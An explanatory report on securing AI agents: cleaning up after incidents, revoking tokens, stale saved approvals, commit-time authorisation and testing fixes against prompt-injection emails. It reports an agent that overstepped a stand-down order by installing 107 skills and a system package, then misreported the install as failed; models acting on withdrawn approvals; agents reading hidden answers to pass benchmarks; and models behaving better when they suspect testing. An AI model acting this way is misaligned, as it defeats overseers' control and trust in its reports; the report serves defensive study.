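*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a clean-up that seemed complete but wasn't. It followed an incident with no attacker at a University of Cincinnati laboratory. The lab's main agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a software tool. The head of the lab decided against it, and a second agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the main agent's work, told it to stand down. The main agent acknowledged the instruction.

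Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. During the discussion, the head said "continué", intending "keep talking", but the main agent treated this as approval to install the tool. Within 12 minutes of receiving the thread, the agent had added 107 skills, overwritten the registry of the lab's own 17 skills and installed a package for the whole machine. It also tried to run an administrator's command, but the machine blocked it. The head of the lab then noticed and stopped the agent.

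About 18 hours after the incident, the oversight agent found the machine-wide package during a routine review, removed it and sent the main agent a formal correction. This first clean-up also gave the main agent's configuration a strict rule against unapproved system changes. But the oversight agent missed all 107 skill directories and the damaged registry. A forensic review found them three days after the incident, though Cuadros and Maiga do not make clear who carried it out. The lab then deleted the added directories, rebuilt the registry and confirmed that its original skills were intact.

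The first review covered installed packages but not the registry or the files on disk. Counting the directories would have exposed the problem, because there were 124 instead of 17. For more than two days after the first clean-up, the platform could have loaded the unauthorised skills.

The main agent's own account would have misled anyone who relied on it. In a message to the oversight agent, the main agent said the installation had failed because a component was missing, although the 107 skills were already on the disk. When the head of the lab later questioned it in detail, it said it had breached its instructions. An agent's report can suggest where to look, but the files and logs are better evidence of what is on the system.

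The new rule was also a weak safeguard, because it was another written instruction to an agent that had already acknowledged one and disobeyed it. Cuadros and Maiga recommend enforcing such refusals in software. The incident is a single case in an unusually permissive system, and Cuadros both built the system and took part in the incident. However, the finding about the clean-up is based on logs from the two reviews and doesn't depend on why the agent acted as it did.

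### Permissions stored in other systems

A repair can add a correct check and still let unauthorised users in. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models repair flaws that let users do things they shouldn't, using 46 real examples from six web applications, including OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system.

One of the OpenEMR flaws was in a page that produces patient reports. A patch by the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro made the page check whether a user had permission to see these reports. But OpenEMR's Front Office and Accounting groups already had that permission, and the patch didn't remove it, so their staff would pass the new check. The official repair also removed the permission from both groups, using scripts that run when someone installs or upgrades the software.

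The same could happen at the retailer. The vendor might make the refund tool check whether the agent is allowed to pay refunds, but the agent will keep passing that check until someone changes its old role in the payment service.

Tightening access can also block legitimate users. In March 2023, OpenEMR's developers added a permission check for prescriptions but used the wrong identifier, which locked out doctors as well. They corrected it in May, a day after a user reported the problem. The retailer should therefore test that the agent can still use the permissions it keeps and none of those it has lost.

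The models' most common mistake was about who should have access. Liu and colleagues found it in 23.4% of the 2,735 patches that could be installed and tested. Applications rarely come with a written access policy, so the models had to infer one from the code. The retailer can instead ask the support manager who should have access.

### How to revoke tokens and keys

Cleaning the agent does not disable credentials that someone has already copied from it. The security training organisation SANS points out that agents use the same kinds of tokens as people, and that a thief who has one needs neither a password nor a second login step. Changing the password of the employee who connected the agent may therefore not stop the thief.

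How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how a service checks tokens. Some services check with the authorisation server that a token is still valid, so they reject a revoked token the next time they receive it. Others accept self-contained tokens, which include their own scopes, expiry time and digital signature. These services can verify the signature themselves, which is fast and works even if the authorisation server is down. But unless they also check for revocation, a revoked token will work until it expires.

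Refresh tokens matter more because they can be used to get new access tokens. Suppose an attacker has copied both of the support agent's inbox tokens, along with any secret the agent's software uses to identify itself, and that each access token lasts an hour. If the retailer revokes only the access token, the attacker can get another within seconds and keep doing so for as long as the refresh token is valid. If the retailer revokes the refresh token, the attacker can't get new access tokens, though any already issued may still work until they expire, which takes at most an hour.

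OAuth has had a standard way to revoke tokens since 2013. The application sends a token to a dedicated address on the authorisation server, which checks that it issued the token to that application and then cancels it. Servers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but for access tokens this is only a recommendation. When a server that supports both cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same consent.

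The request has to come from the application that received the token, so a retailer whose vendor runs the agent's software usually can't send it. The retailer can instead withdraw the agent's access in the email provider's settings. Clicking "disconnect" in the agent's settings is less reliable, since it may delete only the agent's copy of the token and leave the thief's copy working.

Some providers replace a refresh token each time it is used, which makes theft easier to detect. If someone later presents an old token, the provider can infer that two parties have copies and cancel the current token too.

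Services that check tokens themselves must be notified separately when access ends. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one organisation's systems send signed messages to another's when, for example, an administrator disables an account or ends a session. The receiving service can then cut off access without waiting for the token to expire. Both organisations have to support the framework and set up the connection beforehand, and the receiving organisation decides how its service responds. Unless a provider has confirmed that it acts on these signals, the retailer should assume that a self-contained token will work for its full lifetime.

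Revoking the agent's OAuth tokens does not disable its API keys. These keys often have no expiry date, and each service keeps its own list of valid ones, so someone has to sign in to every service and delete the key there, as some of Salesloft's customers had to do for Drift. The team also has to find every key the agent could read, including any in configuration files, logs and old versions of code.

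After a key is stolen, engineers should delete it before moving the software to a new one, even though this interrupts the service. In routine maintenance they usually delete the old key last to avoid an interruption, but after a theft that would let the thief keep using the key during the overlap. They should also check what the stolen key was used to create. If it had enough permissions, the thief may have made a second key or a new account, either of which would still work after the stolen key is deleted.

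### The order of work

The retailer should do the work in this order, because a step taken too early can destroy evidence or expose the new credentials.

1. Copy the agent's memory, settings, schedules, skills and logs. Cleaning will alter or delete many of these, and they are the best record of what happened. Cuadros and Maiga could reconstruct their incident because they had the agent's command history and could compare its files before and after.
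2. Suspend the agent along with its schedules and triggers, so that it can't do further harm or change anything while people investigate.
3. Revoke its tokens and keys. Suspending the agent doesn't stop a thief who is using a copied token elsewhere, and cleaning may take days.
4. Clean the agent or rebuild it, install the vendor's fix, and remove leftovers from the connected services.
5. Issue new credentials. If the retailer did this earlier, an agent that was still contaminated could leak the new ones too.

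If the agent is causing harm, the retailer should suspend it and then immediately copy the evidence. Suspending it may lose information that exists only while the software is running, but usually preserves the stored memory and logs, which deleting the agent could destroy.

Whether to clean or rebuild depends on how confident the team is that it can find every change. Cleaning removes only the changes the team has identified and keeps the rest of the agent's work. Rebuilding from a trusted copy can also remove changes nobody noticed. If the Cincinnati lab had restored its skills folder and registry from a copy made before the incident, it would have removed all 107 unauthorised skills, even though the first review had missed them.

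The copy has to date from before anyone could have exploited the flaw, which may be well before the flaw was discovered. Rebuilding also affects only the agent, so it won't revoke a stolen token, remove a public link to the retailer's customer records or delete a second agent that an attacker has created. Rebuilding is probably the better choice for the retailer, because the agent has short instructions and would lose only a few weeks of notes.

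The retailer should leave the file-sharing service disconnected until someone entitled to approve it has done so, because the manager never reviewed it. Reconnecting every service the agent used before the pause would be the quickest way to issue new credentials, but the new tokens would have the same scopes as the old ones and would restore the agent's access to the file-sharing service.

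## Do earlier approvals still count after something has changed?

Many agents save a user's approval in a settings file so they can skip the prompt next time. A software update can leave that file untouched, and issuing new credentials does not make the agent ask for permission again. After a fix, someone still has to decide whether the saved approvals count.

### How an agent saves a "yes"

Suppose a coding agent asks to run `gh pr view 7888`, which displays proposed code change 7888 on GitHub. The developer agrees and chooses "don't ask again". The approval that the agent saves determines which commands it can later run without asking.

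| What the agent saves | What it can later do without asking |
|---|---|
| The exact command | Run `gh pr view 7888` and nothing else |
| The start of the command, `gh pr view` | View any other proposed change, including in other repositories |
| The name of the tool | Anything the tool can do, which for a terminal means any command |
| A general setting, such as "full access" | Anything the setting covers |

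According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex saves the start of an approved command in the user's own settings, and future runs skip the prompt. Claude Code can save an exact command or a pattern, and the approval stays in force for every later session in the same code repository. Permission to edit files ends with the session. If a prompt can't show everything that a lasting approval would allow, Claude Code offers only a one-time approval.

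When an agent reaches tools through a connector, users can often choose only between "allow once" and "always allow". *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who always allows a file-search tool while working in a sales folder. The tool can then search the user's whole home directory without another prompt.

*When Consent Outlives Context*, which examined eight coding agents, found that approvals can outlast the task or session that justified them. This is residual authority, meaning permission that remains usable after the circumstances behind it have changed. At the retailer, a staff member might once have clicked "always allow" to let the support agent create a public link to a kettle manual. If the agent saved only the tool's name, that approval also covers creating a public link to the customer records.

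### The gap between checking and acting

Software has a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw if it checks that an action is allowed and then acts on that result after something relevant has changed. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer approves a £150 refund at 10:00. At 10:02 the customer's bank reverses the original payment, and at 10:05 the agent pays the refund. The approval was genuine and the amount never changed, but the customer has now got the money back twice.

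With a saved approval, the gap can last for months. The code editor Cursor used to require users to approve each connector's configuration only once. Check Point Research found that Cursor then accepted later edits to that configuration, including changes to the command it ran, without requiring new approval. Anyone who could edit the configuration in a shared project could have replaced a harmless command with one the user had never seen. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists version 1.3 as the fix.

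Even an approval saved for one exact command can become outdated. Developers often let an agent run `npm test`, which runs the project's current test script. If someone rewrites that script, the approved command stays the same but does something different.

### Seventeen approvals that covered too much

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories (vendors' public notices of flaws) about approvals in three agent products. To qualify, an advisory or its CVE record had to name a fixed version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect that went beyond that approval or policy. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. The rules excluded forged approvals, errors in parsing commands, and actions that ran with no approval at all. Santos-Grueiro also left out another four advisories that were open to different readings.

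In five of the 17 cases, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. In the other 12, nothing changed, and the product did more than the user had approved.

| What the user or operator approved | What ran | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|
| A script | A rewritten version of the script | The script's contents |
| A queued action | The same action, after the operator had tightened the policy | The policy |
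| A command shown on screen | The command with extra arguments that the screen hid | Nothing |
| A command in one folder | The same command in another folder | Nothing |
| A plugin at a fixed version | Code from a branch with the same name | Nothing |

An organisation that reviewed only what had changed since each approval would have missed those 12 flaws, because the approval was already too broad, or the prompt incomplete, when the user gave it.

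The sample can't show how common either problem is, since 13 of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw. Santos-Grueiro sorted the cases alone, although an AI agent applying the same rules agreed on 18 of 21 decisions about which advisories to include.

### Checking again at the moment of action

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, which moves the decisive check to the moment when an action takes permanent effect. For the £150 refund, the payment service would have to establish five things before paying:

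1. The supervisor's approval is still in force.
2. The facts it relied on still hold, for example that the bank has not reversed the payment.
3. Any earlier steps are complete, such as logging the returned kettle.
4. The request matches the approved order, amount and account exactly.
5. The job that sent the request is still allowed to run, so nobody has cancelled it.

At least one available justification must satisfy all five conditions by itself. A weaker check would allow different justifications to satisfy different conditions.

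Suppose the supervisor approves a refund in the morning and a colleague updates the order at noon. The supervisor then approves the updated order but later withdraws that second approval. The weaker check would still allow the refund because the morning approval is in force and the withdrawn one matches the current order, even though no approval still in force covers the current order.

Santos-Grueiro built a version of this check called CommitGate. A trusted component collects signed evidence directly from the systems that hold it, rather than from the agent, which might be mistaken or under someone else's influence. CommitGate looks for one complete justification, and the service that carries out the action then verifies it in the same indivisible step as the action.

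If approvals and payments are on separate systems, the approval system can issue a single-use reservation that expires after a short time. If the approval is withdrawn before then, a payment can still go through until the reservation expires. In timing tests, CommitGate's check added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds on average, which a customer waiting for a refund would not notice.

In one test, five models each attempted three retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. The tasks were changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. Santos-Grueiro added an approval that the customer could withdraw, and withdrew it just before the agent made its first change. Without the protective check, the models made 13 unauthorised changes in 15 runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave all 13 full marks. With the check, they made none. When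 the approval stayed in place, the models completed 13 of 15 tasks with the check and 11 without it, so there was no sign that it hindered legitimate work.

The result of zero shows only that the check worked as designed, because the protected service applied the same rule that defined an unauthorised change. The 13 failures are more informative because they show that a benchmark can reward an agent for completing a task it no longer has permission to do.

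A separate experiment with 18 tasks tested whether agents would stop on their own. Their instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. The results below show how many tasks each model completed without valid authority after something had changed.

| Model | Without a notice of the change | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
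| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. In many runs the agent could not have discovered the change. But in 14 of the 36 it could have done so by rereading the records, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those. The stronger models were good at obeying a notice, so it is worth telling an agent that an approval has ended. The service still needs its own check, because an approval can end after the agent last looks.

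Common software for building agents doesn't always include such a check. LangChain's approval feature shows a person the details when the model requests an action, then runs the action after approval without checking them again. In 23 test runs where something changed between the request and the action, LangChain carried out all 28 requested changes without valid authority, but it refused all 28 when CommitGate was added.

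Commit-time authorisation depends on someone listing the facts that matter. If the retailer doesn't list payment reversals, the check will allow a refund the bank has already made. Every relevant action must also go through the protected service, because an agent with another route to the money would bypass the check. The experiments used artificial tasks and deliberately timed changes, so they can't show how often approvals go stale in ordinary work.

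### When a repair of an approval flaw is complete

Software often rebuilds an action between approval and execution, for example by saving it to a file, reloading it later and looking up some of its details again. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which repairs still work when this happens.

Everything the software does under an approval must fall within what the approval covers. To ensure this, a repair has to protect every detail that affects the outcome and that an attacker could change after the approval. The software can either keep the version it checked and run exactly that version, or check the complete final action and run it in one uninterrupted step.

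If Lobster, a tool for running workflows, checks a workflow file and then reads the file again before running it, someone can change the file in between. Running the copy it checked would involve checking the same details, but it would be safe because later changes to the file would have no effect.

Zhu and colleagues modelled four ways in which software rebuilds an approved action and combined each with seven possible repairs. Before running the 28 configurations, they recorded which ones should be safe, and every prediction was right. The repair was sufficient in 16 of the 28.

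| Repair | Result in the four models |
|---|---|
| Check only the approval's identification number | Failed in all four |
| Check or freeze only the first rebuilt version | Worked in two |
| Check the final action, but leave a gap before running it | Failed in all four |
| Check the final action and run it in one step, with or without an earlier check | Worked in all four |
| Freeze every input at the time of the check | Worked in all four |

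In tests on five released software packages, repairs stopped all 60 attempts to replace an approved action with a different one. The software rejected 55 of the attempts and ran the originally approved action in the other five. A partial repair to a package called PromptSpeak protected only the action's target, and the action's content could still be changed in all five attempts.

Even a complete repair of this kind doesn't stop someone from using an approval twice. In one of the five packages, a signed approval prevented changes to the action, but the same signed action could run again. A retailer with that protection could still pay the £150 refund twice unless each approval had a use limit or an expiry date.

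The 28 configurations are variations on only four models, which the researchers wrote themselves. The 60 attempts in the package tests cover only 12 different substitutions, each run five times. The approvals were synthetic, the researchers chose the packages deliberately, and the packages' maintainers have not confirmed the repairs.

The method also needs a person to work out how the software handles an action. This took a median of 63 minutes per case, and some mistakes at that stage made an unsafe repair look safe. The study is therefore better evidence for how to judge a repair than for how many real repairs are complete.

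### Should a fix clear stored approvals?

Clearing every stored approval is the simplest policy because it requires no analysis. It also removes approvals that users gave in response to a misleading prompt and any that an attacker created. Asana did something similar when it reset every connection in June 2025.

The main drawback of clearing all earlier approvals is approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Li and colleagues asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits, and 13 said they chose "always allow" to make prompts go away. Only three read prompts carefully. The sample is small and self-reported, but it suggests that people could soon grant the same broad approvals again, with less thought than before.

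Suppose a company has 100 developers with 30 saved approvals each. Clearing them all could produce 3,000 prompts. If the flaw affected only two approvals per developer, clearing just those would produce 200 prompts, which the developers would be more likely to read. A fix should therefore clear only the approvals that the flaw gives reason to doubt.

The clearest reason to doubt an earlier approval is that the approval system itself was flawed. Seven of the 17 fixes that Santos-Grueiro examined changed what an approval records or what the user sees before giving it. Such a fix can't add details missing from older records. For example, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* began tying reusable approvals to the folder in which the user gave them. If an older approval doesn't name a folder, the software can treat it as covering every folder, which preserves the flaw, or ask the user again, which is safer.

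Another OpenClaw flaw involved small helper programs that launch other programs. OpenClaw's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* explains that "always allow" could cover the helper, and therefore more than the one program the user had in mind. After the fix, new approvals record the program that the helper launches. This change does not by itself narrow approvals already on disk, so users should check what happens to old entries when they update. The August release also carried some older permissions forward. It introduced permission modes, but existing sessions without a mode kept their previous settings, and its configurable default lifetime applies only to future grants.

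An organisation should also clear any approvals that someone could have created or widened while the flaw was open. If the records have no dates, it may have to clear them all.

If a fix replaces the model, the approvals to clear are those that depend on the model's judgement, such as one that lets the retailer's agent pay refunds under £50 without asking. An approval to view one product manual hardly depends on the model, so it can stay in place.

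Suspending old approvals is often better than deleting them. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an "always ask" setting makes the agent prompt for every command, even if the user has already given it lasting approval. An organisation could switch this on after a fix, let users reapprove what they still need, and later delete any old approvals nobody has used. The prompts would come up during real work, when the user can see what the agent is trying to do. Busy users would still get many prompts in a short time, so this suits a short list of risky commands better than everything an agent does.

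Whoever clears approvals needs to find every copy. A developer who uses Claude Code on 20 projects may have 20 separate files of saved approvals, as well as rules that a team shares through its code repository. Claude Code has a screen that lists the rules in force and the file each one comes from. A removed rule stops applying from the agent's next tool call.

Work already under way is a separate problem. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) argues that whoever withdraws authority must also deal with actions the system has already accepted, by letting them finish, blocking them or attaching them to a new authorisation. If the retailer withdraws a refund approval while 50 approved refunds are waiting in a queue, it has to decide what happens to those 50.

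### Approvals with narrower limits and shorter lives

An organisation has less to revoke if its original approvals were narrow. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers users a choice of limits instead of a single "always allow". A user might let the agent search files in one folder, or send attachments from that folder to one recipient. ConLeash then permits anything within those limits and prompts the user again when the agent goes beyond them.

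In a trial with the same 16 people, ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls through because of earlier approvals. Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered a whole tool. Choosing lasting approvals more often didn't necessarily make them less safe, because ConLeash limited each one.

The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which agents went beyond what the user had approved 291 times. ConLeash caught 278 of these cases, and ordinary "always allow" settings caught none. But ConLeash relies on a language model to classify each tool call, and the model can make mistakes. ConLeash also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so an approval with sensible limits could still remain in force after it is no longer needed.

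*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) limits how long a permission lasts by ending it when the part of the task that needed it ends. In one example, a coding agent needs a second file to complete a change. A system called Portico gives the agent access to that file, withdraws the access once the tests pass, and refuses any later attempt to use it. The agent can't renew the permission just by asking, because renewal requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval.

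In controlled tests, Portico refused all 10 attempts to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended. A comparison system that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all 10, and both systems completed the same tasks. The method works only if someone writes down beforehand what each task may need and what counts as finished. That is easier for a code change that has a test than for a customer's complaint, which may be reopened a week later.

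Both approaches still require looking at approvals in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an agent can produce a result the user has forbidden through a series of permitted steps. At the retailer, staff might approve copying customer details into a spreadsheet and, separately, creating a public link to a spreadsheet. Even if each approval were exact and current, together they would let the agent publish the customer records.

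## What evidence shows that a fix works?

The vendor that repaired the retailer's support agent should have at least one email that could steer the agent before the fix. The easiest test is to send that email again. If the agent still obeys it, the fix has failed and nobody needs to test further, but if the agent ignores it, the retailer knows only that this one email no longer works. To learn more, testers can change the email slightly, or people who had no part in the repair can look for any other way to cause the same harm.

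| Test | What testers would do at the retailer | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original failure | Send the email that exposed the flaw | The agent now resists that email |
| Try close variants | Reword the email, or put its text in an attachment | The fix covers more than the original wording |
| Let fresh testers look for other routes | Try to get an improper refund or a customer's record by any means | These testers found no route in the time they had |

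OpenAI replayed known failures before returning its long-running model to staff. Before its October restart, it also let its own agents look for new ways to escape the training environment.

### Repeating the original failure

The simplest test of a fix is to rerun a known attack, and even this catches some bad fixes. For *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected 1,738 public reports of flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Where they had a working attack and a version listed as fixed, they ran the attack against that version, and in 94 cases it still worked. Some of these reports may have named the wrong version, so the researchers also tried the latest release of each package. Two packages were still vulnerable, although every public report listed their latest releases as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000.

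A fix can also pass this test and still be wrong. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path began with the folder's path, which stopped the reported attack. But the check only compared characters, so it treated a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" as part of "target". The developers corrected this more than nine years later.

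Iranmanesh and colleagues say that faulty patches get accepted because the evidence used to write a patch is also used to judge it. They tested this on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java software. One AI agent wrote a working attack, another patched the program until that attack failed, and the first agent then attacked the patched program. In 41 of the 101 runs, it found another attack that worked. A check that only repeated the original attack would have passed all 41 of those patches.

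The system rejected exact repeats but did not check how different each new attack was, so 41% is an upper limit on how often the agent found a meaningfully different one. This matters little for judging the patch, because the patch has failed even if the attack that works is only slightly altered.

Each successful attack led to a new repair and another search, for up to four rounds. The agent found a further attack in 37% of second rounds, 53% of third rounds and 50% of fourth rounds. Only eight runs reached a fourth round, so the later figures are rough, but there was no sign that each repair left fewer attacks to find.

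The researchers tested the finished patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. Of the attacks that the developers' official fix blocks, patches made through repeated attack and repair blocked 84.7% on average, compared with 78.1% for patches made in one pass. The repeated method still missed some of these attacks, and it cost $2.09 per flaw instead of $0.45, which is cheap for most organisations.

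Their scoring also has a rule that the retailer could copy. An attack counts as blocked only if it ran properly and had no harmful effect. If it didn't run, perhaps because the program failed to start, the result is inconclusive and the patch gets no credit. If the retailer's email connector were down during testing, every hostile email would fail, and a careless tester might record a perfect score.

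### Closing one route to the same harm

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, September 2026) examines repairs to benchmarks, the sets of tasks that developers use to measure what agents can do. An agent can sometimes pass a task by finding the answer instead of working it out. The benchmark's maintainers then have to block access to the answer, much as the retailer has to block strangers' access to customer records.

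The study distinguishes two results that a tester might report. Route closure means that repeating the recorded shortcut no longer reaches the protected information. Empirical channel closure means that no fresh attempt reaches that information by any route. The second result applies only to the agents and the number of attempts tested, so it does not prove that no route exists.

A repair has to change something that the running system enforces. In one of the three repairs the study follows, an agent had copied the official solution from a software project's version history. Removing that history from the agent's environment worked, and fresh attempts solved the task honestly. The task's settings also named the version containing the solution, but editing that field would have changed nothing, because the software that ran the task never read it.

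Another task asked agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded a published description from a different place. Blocking one address would not have been enough, so the maintainers cut off outside network access. In nine new attempts, three by each model, no agent reached the description and one completed the task honestly, which showed that the task was still possible but much harder than it had appeared from the earlier scores.

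The remaining repair blocked the recorded route to a hidden test but left a readable copy of the test elsewhere in the environment. It passed the replay because the old shortcut retrieved nothing, but an agent read the copy in one of seven fresh attempts. The maintainers removed the copy, and two models found no other route in a further round.

A few fresh attempts can easily miss a route like this. If agents find it one time in seven, eight attempts will all miss it about 29% of the time ((6/7)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.29). The study's evidence comes from only three tasks in two benchmarks, which is enough to show that a replay can give false reassurance, but not how often it does.

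At the retailer, the vendor might stop the agent from following instructions in emails but leave it vulnerable to the same instructions in a shared file. Replaying the original email would not test text that the agent reads through the file-sharing connector.

### Checking that the agent still does its job

A support agent that refuses every refund will pass any test for improper refunds. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, guard against this kind of fix. In their October 2026 study, AI agents attacked and repaired the programs that mark benchmark tasks. A repair had to pass three gates before the system accepted it:

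1. **Patch review.** A reviewing model rejects any repair that weakens a real check without an adequate replacement, hides the tests or changes what counts as completing the task.
2. **Replay of legitimate work.** Every saved honest solution must still pass.
3. **Fresh attempt.** An agent that has seen neither the marking program nor a solution tries the task from its original instructions, and must pass.

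The researchers measured the effect on 102 tasks with Claude Opus 5. The model completed 93.1% of its attempts honestly before any repairs, 91.2% after repairs that went through all three gates, and 71.2% after repairs without the gates. Removing the gates made the marking programs somewhat harder to attack, but it also eliminated about a fifth of the honest successes.

Of the three checks, replaying legitimate work had the clearest effect. Without it, honest success fell to 87.6%. Removing only the patch review or only the fresh attempt did not lower honest success, so the evidence for those two comes partly from examples. In one, a repair accepted all 11 saved solutions but would have rejected a new one that needed an extra file. The fresh attempt exposed the mistake. Removing the fresh attempt also made the final programs easier to attack.

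The retailer could apply the same gates with a simple process. Someone other than the engineer who wrote the fix would review the changes. The agent would then reprocess last month's genuine refund requests in a test account, followed by complaints it had not seen before.

The study also found that a fix can look much stronger or weaker depending on what the attackers know. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attacks that succeeded.

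| What the attacker had | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of publicly known attacks | 95.4% | 5.2% |
| No special help | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| The marking program's code | 99.3% | 63.1% |

A team that tested only known attacks would have thought the problem was almost solved. The retailer should therefore give its testers the vendor's description of the fix. Most real attackers won't have that description, but some will work out how the fix works by trial and error.

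Testers should still reach their own conclusions. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system whose reviewing agent sees the patch and the test results but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch. The system tests the original attack, close variants and legitimate uses, and keeps a record of anything it could not confirm, marked as unverified. On a benchmark of 230 flaws, it repaired 79.1% on average, compared with 71.9% for the better of two ordinary coding agents. It also differs from those agents in several other ways, so the independent reviewer may explain only part of the difference in results.

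### How often ordinary fixes fall short

Studies of ordinary software give very different failure rates for fixes, mainly because they count different things. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined public records of 25,113 flaws in open-source software. Of these, 1,646 listed more than one patch, usually because developers had to repair several versions of a program. In 641 cases the first fix was incomplete, and in 119 a fix introduced a new bug.

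Those 641 cases are only 2.6% of all the flaws, but the true share is probably higher, because the count includes an incomplete fix only if someone added the later patch to the same record. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of 12%. Its own study, finished in 2022, covers 26 faulty fixes in Linux. Developers corrected most of them within 50 to 200 days, but one spelling mistake remained for 1,564 days.

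Attackers exploit incomplete fixes. Google's Project Zero studies zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone (2021) reported in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For all of 2022, the total was 17 of 41, according to TechTarget. These figures are shares of exploited flaws, so they don't measure how often patches fail.

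More recently, Afonso and colleagues studied AI agents as well as older software. They counted how often a package had another flaw of the same general type after a patch had blocked the earlier attack. These repeats made up at most 10% of each year's reports up to 2024, 14% in 2025 and 45% in the first seven months of 2026. OpenClaw, the agent whose approval flaws were discussed earlier, accounted for 50 of the 125 repeats in 2026. Without OpenClaw, the 2026 share was still 34%.

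A repeat may be a different bug, and the rise may partly reflect closer scrutiny, including by AI tools that search for flaws. Among AI agents and tools, repeats since the start of 2025 came a median of 11 days after the previous report, and 80% came within a month. Keeping the support agent switched off for that month would cost the retailer about £45,000 in staff time, so the retailer would probably do better to switch it back on and watch the vendor's security notices closely.

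### What 300 clean tests can tell the retailer

Suppose new testers send the repaired support agent 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. The calculation applied earlier to Claude Opus 5's 129 browser tests gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the true success rate. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of tests, gives almost the same answer.

If one in 1,000 of the retailer's 2,000 daily emails is hostile, it receives 730 hostile emails a year. A perfect result in 300 tests is still compatible with a 1% success rate, or about seven successful attacks a year. The real number may be zero, but 300 tests can't establish that. To bring the upper limit down to one a year, the retailer would need about 2,190 tests without a successful attack.

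Whether seven is too many depends on the permission. Seven improper refunds of £200 would cost £1,400, slightly less than paying staff to answer the emails for one day. Seven leaks of customer records could be far more serious. So 300 tests might be enough for one permission and far too few for another.

The calculation also depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the testers had only 10 different tricks and wrote each one in 30 ways. If every version of a trick succeeds or fails together, they have in effect run only 10 tests, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 26%, which would allow around 190 successes a year. This danger is realistic. In the research described earlier, the researchers who collected thousands of working attacks on a small model suspected that many were the same trick in different words.

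Another assumption is that real attacks resemble the test emails, but attackers have good reason to make theirs different. Suppose one in every 1,000 emails that the testers might have written would succeed as an attack. A random sample of 300 would include none of these 74% of the time. An attacker who finds one can keep sending it. If all 730 hostile emails in a year were copies of it, and each produced a £200 refund, the retailer would lose £146,000.

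Attackers can also try again, because a model may respond differently to the same email each time. An email that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. The 1% limit applies only to emails like those in the test, so the retailer should expect a determined attacker to succeed more often.

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.2, so an agent may behave better in tests than with ordinary customers. In October 2026 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR agreed as a best guess, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

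### When old test results expire

A test result describes one version of an agent under the tested conditions. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, an October 2026 study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, shows how a program can pass every test and later become unsafe without any change to its own code.

In one study, researchers had AI models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check for permission before acting, to make them more efficient or easier to maintain without breaking any rules. One kind of rewrite saved the result of a permission check and checked again only when the user's token changed. It ran faster and passed every test.

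The researchers then changed the service's rules so that a user's permission could depend on a grant from someone else. Withdrawing that grant did not change the user's token, so the faster program kept acting after the permission had ended. The original program stayed correct because it checked permission on every request.

Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote, 22 were unsafe under the new rules, although all had passed the full set of earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The original programs stayed correct in every case.

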